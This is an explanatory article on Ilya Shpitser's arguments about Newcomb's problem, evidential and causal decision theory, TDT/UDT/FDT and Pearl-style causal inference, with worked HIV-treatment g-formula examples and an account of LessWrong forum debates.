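# Ilya Shpitser on Newcomb's problem, TDT, UDT and MIRI's decision theory program

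## Newcomb's problem and the decision theories in dispute

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of its actions are uncertain. Under most theories, the agent should maximize expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ on which probabilities to use, and the standard example of this disagreement is Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a choice that someone has already predicted. Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, argued about such problems from about 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where several newer decision theories were developed.

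Causal inference is the branch of statistics concerned with estimating the effects of actions, often from non-experimental data. According to the VideoLectures biography *Ilya Shpitser*, Shpitser completed his doctorate at UCLA in 2008 under Judea Pearl, who developed many of the field's graphical methods. He was at Johns Hopkins University by the time of a 2024 lecture included in SciVideos' *Talks by Ilya Shpitser*. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), Pearl credits Shpitser and others with proving that Pearl's three rules for reducing causal questions to observable probabilities are complete, meaning that if the rules can't answer a question, no other method can answer it from the same data and assumptions.

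Shpitser's views on Newcomb's problem, though, come from forum comments and a talk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, not from a paper on the newer theories. In a comment in *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies*, he recalled that the talk was about using causal graphs to solve such problems. He added that the idea was not original, since Spohn had something similar in 2012, and that he thought none of it was interesting or relevant to AI safety.

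### The problem and the evidential answer

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in 1969. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a version with a fallible predictor. An agent stands before two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and gone away. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

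Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it:

```
EDT: choose the act a that maximizes  Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)
```

The vertical bar means "given that", and U is the utility of an outcome, here simply dollars. The agent treats her own act as a piece of evidence about the world, including evidence about what the predictor did:

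```
one box:    0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0      = $990,000
two boxes:  0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000  = $11,000
```

So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first line, evidently a slip, since they get $990,000 from the same probabilities later in the paper.) One-boxing would still come out ahead with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate, as long as it was equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers.

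EDT's formula uses probabilities conditional on each act, which are undefined for any act the agent gives zero probability. An agent who is certain beforehand that she will take both boxes therefore cannot evaluate taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT because an agent with firm enough expectations about her own actions can end up doing anything.

### Observing and intervening

Causal decision theorists have a more basic complaint, that conditional probabilities are the wrong quantity for evaluating an action. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) gives an example in which people with severe headaches take more aspirin and also have longer headaches. In a survey, higher doses can then go with longer headaches, and in the paper's model this happens even when the drug has no effect. Severity is a confounder, which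 is roughly a common cause of an action and its outcome that makes their correlation differ from the action's effect. Someone who observes a high dose learns something about how severe the patient's headache is, but someone who assigns the dose without regard to severity does not.

Pearl's notation keeps the two situations apart. P(y | t) is the probability of outcome y among people who are seen to take dose t, while P(y | do(t)) is its probability when somebody sets the dose to t. To get from one to the other an analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows say what would change under intervention, not only which variables are correlated. In the aspirin case, arrows run from severity to dose, from severity to duration and from dose to duration. The analyst then performs "surgery" on the graph. This means deleting every arrow into the variable that the intervention sets (the definition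 in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) is the same), fixing that variable's value, and leaving every other mechanism as it was. With z for severity, the difference comes down to one factor:

```
observe the dose:  P(y | t)     = Σz P(y | t, z) × P(z | t)
set the dose:      P(y | do(t)) = Σz P(y | t, z) × P(z)
```

The upper line weights each level of severity by how common it is among people who chose dose t, and the lower line by how common it is in the whole population. If nobody has recorded severity, the lower line can't be used directly, and there may or may not be another way to compute the answer. Much of Shpitser's technical work is about when there is. For instance, in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) study which effects of an action one can still compute after taking some measurements, in graphs with hidden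 common causes.

Causal decision theory (CDT) puts the intervention into the formula for choice:

```
CDT: choose the act a that maximizes  Σ P(outcome | do(a)) × U(outcome)
```

In the usual causal graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction settles what is in the opaque box, and the payoff depends on the box and the act together. Setting the act deletes the arrow from predisposition to act. The path from act back to prediction is gone, and the probability that the box is full, call it p, is the same whichever act the agent considers:

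```
one box:    p × $1,000,000
two boxes:  p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000  = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000
```

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever p is. But the predictor can follow this reasoning and leaves the opaque box empty, so CDT agents typically get only $1,000. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, reports and rejects the causal decision theorists' reply that the predictor has simply chosen to reward irrational people, much as a superintelligence might reward people who believe that the sky is green.

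### Why the arrows matter

The CDT result depends entirely on where the arrows go, which probabilities alone do not determine. A Bayesian network is a diagram that encodes how a joint probability distribution factorizes into a product of simpler terms, but it does not by itself specify the effects of interventions. For example, the chains a → b → c and a ← b ← c correspond to the products P(a)P(b | a)P(c | b) and P(c)P(b | c)P(a | b), and any distribution that fits one also fits the other.

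Suppose each variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, b matches a 90% of the time, and c matches b 90% of the time, with the two matches independent. Then a and c agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), whether the causal graph is a → b → c or a ← b ← c. If we set a to 1 in the first graph, c equals 1 with probability 0.82. In the second, surgery cuts the arrow into a, so c is unaffected and equals 1 with probability 0.5. More observations of the same three variables would never distinguish the two graphs, but an experiment on a would do so quickly. *Identification of direction in gene networks from expression and methylation* illustrates the same problem in biology with a diagram of three graphs that are identical as Bayesian networks but different as causal ones.

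Pearl holds that causal reasoning needs a language of its own. Mlodozeniec and colleagues disagree, because an analyst can write a single probability distribution over two worlds, the observed one and the one after the intervention, and state which mechanisms carry over between them. For aspirin this gives the right answer without any do(x). But the statement about what carries over is effectively a causal assumption, and they warn that graphs which are interchangeable as Bayesian networks are no longer interchangeable when used to define interventions. They disagree with Pearl mostly about notation, and neither side thinks that survey frequencies are enough.

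### The smoking lesion

EDT does worse in the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer 99% of the time, compared with 1% for everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes, because surgery on the causal graph removes the arrow from lesion to smoking, so smoking leaves her $1,000 better off. An EDT agent refrains if smoking would raise her estimate of having the lesion by even slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point, although refraining does not reduce her risk of cancer.

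Some defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defense". The agent can feel her urge to smoke, and once she has taken the urge into account, her decision is no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this defense works for a version of EDT, but note that the same version takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded that the two problems have the same structure, so that a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain. Yudkowsky thinks they overlooked a difference, and he argues for it using only CDT's own standards. He replaces smoking with chewing gum, because smoking does cause cancer in real life and readers find that hard to set aside. Before the predictor makes a forecast, a CDT agent would commit to taking one box if she could, because the commitment would cause the predictor to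 fill it. She would see no point in committing to give up gum or cigarettes, because that would not change a gene or a lesion. The predictor's action depends on how the agent decides, while the lesion does not. The newer theories try to capture that dependence without requiring the agent to have made a commitment beforehand.

### TDT, UDT and FDT

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In his timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent treats her choice as fixing the output of a computation that may occur in several places, possibly including the predictor's model of her. TDT applies Pearl's surgery to the node for that output. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* compares this with setting the act itself, which yields CDT, and with setting the agent's physical "innards". The latter also leads to one-boxing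 but does not cover a distant agent who happens to run the same algorithm. Yudkowsky argues that a TDT agent takes one box, chews the gum, and in some circumstances cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and the name now covers a family of theories. A UDT agent chooses the policy that is best by her prior, the probabilities she held before seeing anything, without updating on her observations. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin that lands badly for the agent. It then asks her for money, explaining that if the coin had landed well, it would have given her a larger reward, provided she was someone who would pay after a bad toss. A TDT agent updates on the result of the toss and refuses, while a UDT agent pays because paying is part of the policy that looked best before the toss.

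Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 successor to TDT. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results. In the 99% version of Newcomb's problem, she calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but she does so by intervening on that output instead of conditioning on her act. In the smoking lesion problem, she smokes. FDT relies on logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would follow if a computation returned an output that it does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of these exists.

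MIRI researchers differ on what the term "FDT" covers. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation with staff of the funder Open Philanthropy, MIRI's Abram Demski calls FDT with updating "basically TDT", while his colleague Rob Bensinger thinks the term was meant only for UDT-like theories. Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, classifies decision theories by whether an agent identifies with her algorithm or her body, whether she evaluates options by causal or evidential reasoning, and whether she updates. He regards FDT as mainly a position on the first of these questions.

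MIRI was interested in decision theory for designing machine intelligence as well as for solving Newcomb's problem. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* discusses which decision theory one would build into a machine intelligence, and what an agent built that way would do. A theory is awkward for such a machine if it recommends its own replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT does this, because a CDT agent with the opportunity would modify herself to stop using CDT in future problems. They want a single rule that an agent would have no reason to abandon, and that gives the benefits of precommitment without committing in advance. Bensinger describes the 2017 paper as a first step towards closing the gap between MIRI and academic philosophers, and concedes that for this reason it passed over many of the interesting details.

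## Shpitser's argument that decisions from data need a causal theory

Shpitser began with EDT because he thought the newer theories were based on it. UDT in particular seemed to him to derive from EDT, and he described his Oxford talk as an explanation of why EDT was a bad foundation. He also thought that people on LessWrong were taking the problems in the wrong order. Confounding arises even without a predictor, whenever someone tries to learn a drug's effects from hospital records. He suspected that people who liked EDT hadn't realized how hard confounding is to deal with.

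One commenter replied that Shpitser had misread both UDT and the forum. The commenter said UDT was meant to improve on both EDT and CDT, and saw little technical resemblance between UDT and EDT. The commenter also claimed to be the only person there who had really bothered to argue for EDT, and still didn't think it was a good theory. This is a fair account of UDT's purpose, but it doesn't resolve Shpitser's worry. An agent that chooses policies still needs a way to predict their results, and in Garrabrant's classification the choice between causal and evidential reasoning is separate from the choice about updating. An updateless agent that predicted by naively conditioning on historical records would have the same trouble with confounding as an updating agent that did the same.

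### The HIV example

Shpitser's standard test concerned HAART, a combination drug therapy for HIV. Researchers have records of 100 patients. At the start they randomized who got the drug (A0). Some time later they measured each patient's vital signs (W), and doctors used these, along with the earlier treatment, to decide who would get the drug at the second stage (A1). Finally the researchers noted who had died (Y). The patient's underlying health, which nobody recorded, affects both the vital signs and the chance of death:

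```
A0 → W → A1 → Y        A0 → A1        A0 → Y
hidden health → W      hidden health → Y
```

A new patient arrives from the same population, and the doctor wants to keep him alive. The doctor must decide whether to give him the drug at both stages, at one of them, or not at all.

Shpitser gave no figures, so the ones below are purely illustrative. They cover two of the four possible plans.

| | Treated both times | Never treated |
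|---|---|---|
| Bad vital signs at the second stage | 40% | 60% |
| Deaths among those with bad vital signs | 50% | 60% |
| Deaths among those with good vital signs | 5% | 10% |

The percentages in the top row depend only on the early treatment. Suppose also that doctors gave the later treatment to 90% of patients with bad vital signs and to 10% of those with good ones. The drug looks helpful in every row, yet the raw death rates, p(Y | A0, A1), point the other way:

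```
treated twice:  (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05) / 0.42 = 43.6%
never treated:  (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.10) / 0.42 = 17.1%
```

The 0.42 is the share of early-treated patients who went on to get the second treatment and, coincidentally, the share of patients not treated early who went without it. Six in seven of the patients treated twice had bad vital signs, against one in seven of those never treated, so comparing the two groups largely means comparing sick people with healthy people. Shpitser took EDT to recommend the plan with the lower raw death rate. On that reading, EDT recommends withholding a drug that works.

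An obvious fix is to compare death rates separately for patients with bad and good vital signs, then average them using the overall frequency of each, p(W). If half the patients got the early treatment, then half of all patients had bad vital signs, and the average death rates are 27.5% for treating twice and 35% for never treating. Treating twice correctly comes out better, but its benefit is too small because the method leaves out the improvement in vital signs that early treatment causes. With slightly different numbers, the order would be wrong too. If the death rates after two treatments were 62% for bad vital signs and 12% for good, the method would give 37% for treating twice and 35% for never treating, although the correct figures would be 32% and 40%.

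Judea Pearl and James Robins studied nearly the same case in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, a 1995 paper that went online much later (Pearl and Robins, 2013). Their patients have AIDS, the drug is bactrim, and the intermediate measurement is whether the patient has had a common opportunistic infection. They call stratifying on something the treatment affects one of the deadliest sins of experimental design, because it holds constant a variable that lies between the action and its result. Stratifying this way also makes the treated and untreated patients within each group less alike, because a patient whose vital signs are bad despite early treatment probably has a more severe underlying illness than one whose vital signs are bad without it.

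### Deriving the g-formula

The right calculation starts from the causal graph. Setting both treatments removes the factors that describe how patients came to be treated, and leaves the other factors alone. With u for hidden health:

```
p(y | do(a0, a1)) = Σw Σu p(u) p(w | a0, u) p(y | a0, w, a1, u)
```

Nobody can evaluate this directly, because it contains u. But the researchers randomized the early treatment, so u is independent of a0, and p(u) p(w | a0, u) equals p(w | a0) p(u | a0, w). The doctors chose the later treatment by looking only at a0 and w, so once those are known, a1 carries no further information about u. This means p(u | a0, w) equals p(u | a0, w, a1). Substituting both and summing over u gives a formula in which hidden health no longer appears:

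```
p(y | do(a0, a1)) = Σw p(w | a0) p(y | a0, w, a1)

treat twice:  0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23%
never treat:  0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 40%
```

This is the g-formula for the example. It differs from the failed repair only in replacing p(w) with p(w | a0), which accounts for the early treatment's effect on the vital signs. When a commenter complained that the question couldn't be answered without the missing health data, Shpitser replied that it could, and that statisticians had found many ways around unobserved confounders in the previous century. He also said that his own field had got this example wrong until the late 1980s. Pearl and Robins credit the formula to work Robins published in 1986.

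This difficulty arises in HIV research. According to the review *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies*, before 2016 patients began antiretroviral therapy only after their count of CD4 immune cells had dropped below a threshold, and the therapy then raised the count. The software paper *gfoRmula* says that standard regression generally fails in such cases. It adds that the g-formula depends on assumptions the data cannot test, including that researchers have measured enough to adjust for confounding.

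That dependence is a large part of Shpitser's point. Suppose the doctors had also based their decisions on how ill each patient looked, but had not recorded it. The table could contain exactly the same frequencies, and 23% and 40% could both be wrong. A reader could not tell from the table whether the doctors had done this.

He later set the HIV case among four medical problems, each with a known solution, and challenged users of EDT to solve them all without causal vocabulary. The probabilities to compare are these:

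```
randomized trial:                            p(y | a)
doctors used a recorded case history c:      Σc p(y | a, c) p(c)
two treatments with w measured in between:   Σw p(y | a0, w, a1) p(w | a0)
hidden confounder, but a known mechanism w:  Σw p(w | a) Σa′ p(y | w, a′) p(a′)
```

The last line applies to a deliberately absurd remedy for stomach cancer, which works only by changing gut bacteria. An unrecorded factor influences both who takes the remedy and who gets cancer, but it doesn't affect the bacteria directly. One can therefore estimate the remedy's effect on the bacteria, estimate the bacteria's effect on cancer while adjusting for who took the remedy, and combine the two. The advice to "adjust for the confounders" would be useless here, because there is no recorded common cause to condition on. The right formula depends on the causal graph, and Shpitser thought anyone who patched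 EDT case by case would end up reinventing the theory of interventions.

### "I treat this patient"

The defenders' best reply is that EDT doesn't require an agent to use the raw death rates. "I treat this patient" is a different event from "a patient in the records was treated", and an agent who knows why she is giving the drug shouldn't reason as if her case were a random one from the treated group. For example, people who throw away expensive things are probably rich, but someone who considers throwing away her television to find out whether she is rich has misunderstood the evidence. On this view, the agent needs P(this patient dies | I treat him, records), and the frequency in the records is a bad estimate of it.

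One defender worked through the HIV case along these lines. At the second stage, the agent has seen the vital signs and knows about the first treatment. Nothing else influenced the later treatment, so given what she has observed, conditioning on that treatment gives the same probability of death as intervening on it. At the first stage, she has nothing to adjust for because the early treatment was randomized. She only needs to work out in advance what she will do at the second stage. If she fixes a whole plan in advance, her choice depends only on the records, which she has already seen, so conditioning and intervening again give the same probability.

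Shpitser objected that conditioning on the vital signs blocks part of the early treatment's effect and opens a misleading path through hidden health. That's a sound objection to a single calculation which holds W fixed for both treatments. It doesn't touch the defender's version. If the agent plans to treat at both stages, ordinary probability theory tells her that

```
P(death | my plan) = Σw P(w | a0) P(death | a0, w, a1)
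```

which has the same form as the g-formula. She can take both terms on the right from the records and will get 23%. What she must not take from the records is how often doctors gave the later treatment to patients with bad vital signs, since her own plan has replaced their habits. So the reply works, provided she knows which parts of the records still apply to her patient. This is the kind of assumption about what carries over that Mlodozeniec and colleagues put into their aspirin model, and the frequencies alone don't supply it.

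### Whether the repaired theory is still EDT

Shpitser said that the defender had improved EDT so much that it had become CDT. He argued that the textbook definition of EDT uses conditional expectations and contains no confounders, causal graphs or do(x). If P(this patient dies | I treat him) equals p(y | do(a0, a1)), he said, then whoever calculates it is by definition a causal decision theorist. He gave EDT no credit for calling this "what we meant all along" after others had invented the notation.

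One defender had said that EDT needs no do(x) when there are no confounders, and Shpitser answered that nobody can state that condition in the language of probability. He had in mind a paper he wrote with VanderWeele. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) compares six candidate definitions. Statisticians traditionally called a variable a confounder if it preceded the treatment and was associated with both treatment and outcome. But adjusting for such a variable can create bias where there was none, for example when one hidden factor influences the variable and the treatment, and another influences the variable and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser propose instead that a confounder is a member of some minimal set of pre-treatment variables that suffices to remove confounding, where "minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would suffice. They define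 the absence of confounding through potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to each person under each treatment, so their definition of a confounder is also causal.

The defender objected that CDT has no monopoly on mathematics, and that nobody would forbid an EDT agent to use Pythagoras's theorem. Shpitser replied that CDT does have a monopoly on the causal calculus, because anyone who uses it is using CDT or an extension of CDT.

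That claim is too strong, and Newcomb's problem is a counterexample. Suppose two agents accept the same causal graph, in which a predisposition causes both the act and the prediction, and agree about how accurate the predictor is. One conditions on her act and takes one box, while the other intervenes on her act and takes both. They share every causal belief, and may have reached those beliefs by the same statistical methods, but they use different formulas to choose. In the hospital the formulas agree because the agent has observed everything that links her choice to the patient's health. In Newcomb's problem they disagree because she hasn't observed the predisposition. A researcher can likewise estimate a drug's effect with do(x) without adopting any theory of choice.

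Shpitser argued that if "I do X" obeys the axioms of do(x), the defender's theory is CDT in other notation, and if it doesn't, the theory gives wrong answers. But he also thought that CDT fails on Newcomb's problem, so by his own standards, departing from do(x) isn't always a mistake.

The philosopher Olav Vassend comes closer to a defensible version of the charge. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) argues that if evidential theorists may use any causal reasoning to get their probabilities, the difference between the theories almost disappears. An evidential theorist could simply stipulate that her probability of cancer given smoking equals the probability of cancer given do(smoking), and then smoke. The repaired EDT is more principled because it lets conditioning stand in for intervention only where the agent's model makes the two equal, so it still recommends taking one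 box. But it needs an account of when they are equal, which the forum defenders found difficult to give.

A commenter illustrated this with a person who wakes at a random hour in a dark room without a clock. In the past, she has always gone back to sleep if she woke before 7:00 and got up if she woke later. She is late only if she arrives after her boss, whose alarm goes off at 7:00. The time influences both whether she gets up and whether her boss does, just as a predisposition in Newcomb's problem influences both the act and the prediction. If she reasons as an EDT agent does about the boxes, she stays in bed, because doing so is evidence that it is still early and her boss is asleep. The defender replied that such correlations normally arise because people look at a clock and act on what they see, so they don't apply to someone who can't see one. But the commenter had already ruled out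 a clock, and pointed out that the two problems' causal graphs have the same shape. An agent who treats the problems differently must be relying on something other than the graph, perhaps the names of the variables.

In the end the defender conceded that the causal reasons behind the data matter, because they determine which model fits the agent's own situation. This supports much of Shpitser's argument, since an agent who learns from other people's behavior needs to know why they behaved as they did, whichever formula she uses afterwards. The critic went further, naming the theory "nsheppard-EDT" after its defender and describing it as the second half of CDT. That description, like Shpitser's claim, is too strong, because the defender's rule conditions on the act in Newcomb's problem, where intervening gives the opposite answer.

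Some evidentialists wouldn't concede even that much. In *Causal Decision Theory and the agent's perspective*, the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed denies that having to act forces anyone to care about causation beyond statistical co-variation. The two hospitals with identical records are awkward for this position, because the doctor needs some further fact about how the earlier doctors chose. Even if she can describe that fact without the word "cause", it has to serve the same purpose in her decision as a causal assumption.

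Vassend also argues that conditioning on confounders cannot capture all of CDT. Someone who knows nothing about repairs might own a computer that mostly works. Leaving it alone won't change the chance that it works, and tinkering will lower it. If these are claims about conditional probabilities, they are inconsistent whenever there is any chance that she will tinker. The overall chance that the computer works is an average over what she might do, so the possibility of tinkering brings it below the chance given that she leaves the computer alone. CDT avoids the problem by taking the undisturbed computer as its baseline. An EDT agent can say that leaving the computer alone raises the chance that it works, and she too will leave it alone. Vassend thinks this misdescribes her reason, a weaker objection than saying she would do the wrong thing.

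### A rule that someone could run

Shpitser's patience ran out mostly over vagueness. One defender had compared EDT to AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computer program as a hypothesis about the world. Some of those programs do causal analysis, so with enough data such an agent would come to rely on them without anyone having put causation into its decision rule. Shpitser answered that AIXI is uncomputable and therefore isn't a competitor. He asked for a decision algorithm that met three conditions:

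- he could read it and follow it step by step;
- it took the standard examples, such as Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, as input;
- it returned an action.

The defender then wrote one down. Given a causal graph of the agent's situation, CDT returns the act with the highest expected utility under P(payoff | do(act), observations), and EDT uses P(payoff | act, observations) instead. The defender added that if Shpitser wanted a procedure for turning a verbal description of Newcomb's problem into a graph, Shpitser probably knew more about that than the defender did.

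This adequately answers the three conditions once somebody has supplied the graph, and CDT needs a graph just as much. But it leaves out the step that Shpitser's medical problems were meant to test, getting from a set of records to a model of the new patient. Another defender said that this step was non-trivial but not part of the agent's decision problem. One can divide the work that way, as Vassend's critics do when they say that EDT takes its probabilities as given. But then a doctor who has only patient records can't use EDT until somebody else has done the causal inference. Shpitser said that only Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had seriously tried to solve the HIV problem in non-causal terms. The two had worked on it as a side topic at a workshop and had run out of time.

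Shpitser was more careful when someone asked him to prove that every correct method must amount to CDT. He said he hadn't made the claim formal enough to prove, and listed conditions under which he thought CDT was right. The domain must have no causal loops, and the agent must know its structure. Her utility must depend only on outcomes within the domain, and when she sets a variable, her action must cut it off from its usual causes. Lastly, the domain must not be "crazy" enough to need adjustments like those in TDT. He said all of these conditions hold in the HIV example, but he wasn't sure how to state the last one formally, or that anyone else knew how.

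## Newcomb's problem, TDT and what its causal diagrams mean

Shpitser thought Newcomb's problem was one of the cases where CDT did need adjusting. He compared its failure there with EDT's failure in the hospital example, which occurs because EDT has no way to express confounding. CDT similarly has no way to express linked decisions, which are decisions or predictions that vary together because they depend on the same disposition or computation. A CDT agent can consider setting one variable or several, but she treats each intervention as separate and can't express the link between her choice and the predictor's forecast. Shpitser called this an ontological issue, since CDT lacks any term for the link. He wanted to extend CDT's language, and he said that TDT and its relatives essentially do this.

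He gave a similar diagnosis when he summarized a recorded talk, apparently the Oxford one, for another commenter. According to his summary, CDT fails on Newcomb's problem because it doesn't properly represent the situation, and EDT doesn't either, so it will fail on similar problems. Elsewhere he wrote that the confusing part was representing the situation correctly, and that one could essentially solve this by "playing with graphs".

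### What the agent sets

In the usual graph, the agent's disposition causes both her act and the prediction, and surgery on the act doesn't change the prediction. Setting the disposition instead keeps both arrows leaving it, so the prediction changes along with the act. If the predictor reads dispositions correctly 99% of the time, setting the disposition to one-box yields $990,000 on average, and setting it to two-box yields $11,000.

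These are EDT's figures, but here they come from an intervention, and they depend on a causal assumption that EDT doesn't need. The calculation puts the whole 1% error in the predictor's reading. Suppose instead that the predictor reads dispositions perfectly, and that 1% of the time a muscle twitch makes the agent do the opposite of what she is disposed to do. If half of all agents have each disposition, the records of acts and predictions look exactly as before. The effects of setting the disposition do not:

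```
set disposition to one-box:  0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,010
set disposition to two-box:  0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $0             = $990
```

The one-boxing disposition does better either way, but its value depends on where the error enters. Nobody could find that out by counting how often the predictor had been right, which is the same difficulty as with the hospital records.

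This doesn't explain why an agent may regard herself as setting a disposition that she had before she saw the boxes. One commenter avoided the question by drawing an arrow from the act to the prediction, and said that CDT takes one box once it has the right graph. The commenter argued that a perfect predictor's forecast can't differ from the act, so a graph in which surgery can make them differ contradicts the problem. Others objected that arrows should follow physical causation, and that an act can't affect an earlier prediction without time travel. The commenter was willing to count a perfect predictor as a time traveler. But a predictor can be right 99% of the time without time travel, so this doesn't justify the arrow in the usual version of the problem.

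Another commenter proposed a two-way "correlation arrow" between act and prediction, along which the agent's decision could propagate. Shpitser answered that one may draw any kind of edge as long as one defines what it means, or more precisely what its absence means. In his own papers, a double-headed arrow stands for hidden common causes left out of the diagram, while a plain line can stand for two variables that influence each other until they reach equilibrium. The two edges have different implications for data. In the graph A → B ↔ C ← D, A gives no further information about C once D is known. If a plain line joins B and C instead, this holds only when B is also known.

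A double-headed arrow in the usual sense wouldn't help CDT with Newcomb's problem, because setting the act deletes every arrow into it, including this one. If the decision could still have an effect through that arrow, the agent would also give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem, where a hidden common cause links her act to an outcome she cares about. An extension of CDT has to treat the predictor and the lesion differently, and an arrow that only marks correlation doesn't distinguish them.

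### Spohn's route to one box

In 2012 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal decision theorists should take one box. An ordinary decision model contains the available acts and the state of the world, but leaves out the deliberation that leads to the act. Spohn adds a "reflexive" model, in which the agent's decision situation (her beliefs, desires and intentions) is itself a cause of what she does. The predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to that situation, so the best intention to have, judged causally, is to take one box, as in the $990,000 calculation. Shpitser had this work in mind when he later said that his Oxford talk wasn't original.

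Spohn applies the same method to the toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers a large prize to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next day. The winner gets the money before having to drink, so drinking brings no further benefit. Someone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention. In Spohn's model, the intention causes both the prize and the drinking, and a causal decision theorist can rationally drink.

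A critic on the forum replied that nobody can make a decision in advance. When the time comes, the agent must decide again whether to drink, and if she can still refuse, her earlier commitment wasn't real. The objection also applies to setting one's disposition in Newcomb's problem. Spohn's answer works for an agent whose intentions reliably produce her acts, but it doesn't show that someone standing in front of a full box would lose anything by changing her mind.

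Forum participants also disagreed about whether Spohn had extended CDT. One held that CDT is only a rule for using the probabilities of outcomes given do(act), so a new way of finding those probabilities doesn't change the theory. Another counted Spohn's theory as an extension and remarked that his intention nodes were very similar to the nodes for computations in TDT. They are very similar in Newcomb's problem, because in both theories the agent intervenes on a node upstream of her act, rather than on the act itself, and that node also has an arrow to the prediction.

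### Interventionist decision theory

Causal graphs entered the debate long before either theory. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a 1994 proposal by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour. They suggested that evidential and causal decision theorists could use the same formula for expected utility, and that the two camps really disagreed about whether an act counts as an intervention. An agent who thinks her choice is independent of her disposition conditions on do(act) and takes both boxes. If she thinks her choice comes from her disposition, she conditions on the act itself and takes one box.

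Schwarz doubts that the agent is entitled to think her choice is free of her disposition's influence. For an act to be an intervention in the technical sense, something independent of the disposition must be able to change it. Nothing can if the disposition fully determines the act and the predictor errs only by reading the disposition imperfectly. The agent still faces a decision. Schwarz points out that robots do too, and almost nobody thinks their choices are uncaused. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles would technically be interventions, but she doesn't control them, so they can't be what she is choosing between.

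Schwarz takes a further objection from Reuben Stern. Suppose a smoker thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, she has a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of getting cancer, and under the second, both chances are 10%. The two events are independent under each hypothesis. But intervening to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis, so conditioning on it raises her probability of cancer from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. She would be avoiding cigarettes because of a spurious correlation, even though she had conditioned on an intervention.

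Stern's remedy is to evaluate each act under every causal hypothesis, then average the results, weighted by the agent's current confidence in each hypothesis. Schwarz at first thought that this led to two-boxing without interventions, if the agent treated "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as separate hypotheses. Schwarz was less sure in *IDT again*, after a conversation with Stern. Giving the empty box a probability of 1 makes it hard to keep the arrow from the prediction to the box, because standard causal models don't allow an arrow that makes no difference to the probabilities. If the agent knows how accurate the predictor is, she arguably has only one causal model to consider. She should then be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides, and Schwarz finds it hard to see how two-boxing could be rational in that case.

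Schwarz sees this as a reason to be wary of causal models in decision theory, but it also supports Shpitser's diagnosis. Surgery on the act assumes a choice that is independent of the disposition, and Newcomb's problem, as described, seems to exclude such a choice.

### What TDT adds

TDT therefore had predecessors. Yudkowsky openly presents it as an extension of causal decision networks and uses Pearl's notation. He adds a node for the output of a computation, and explains the need for it with an example. Suppose someone has inspected two distant calculators that are about to work out the same long multiplication. She knows the physical state of both machines, but not the answer. Once she sees one display, she can predict the other. An ordinary causal graph would make the displays independent given everything she knew about their causes, so it can't represent her uncertainty correctly. In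 Yudkowsky's graph, the added node represents the unknown answer and has an arrow to each display.

An agent's decision is the output of a computation, and the same computation may run in more than one place. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of her own program, for example, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. If the agent sets only her own act, the copy's act doesn't change, and defecting earns her $1 more whatever the copy does. Setting her own intention gives the same result, because the copy has a separate intention. If she sets the output of the program they share, both acts change together, so she compares $2 for cooperating with $1 for defecting.

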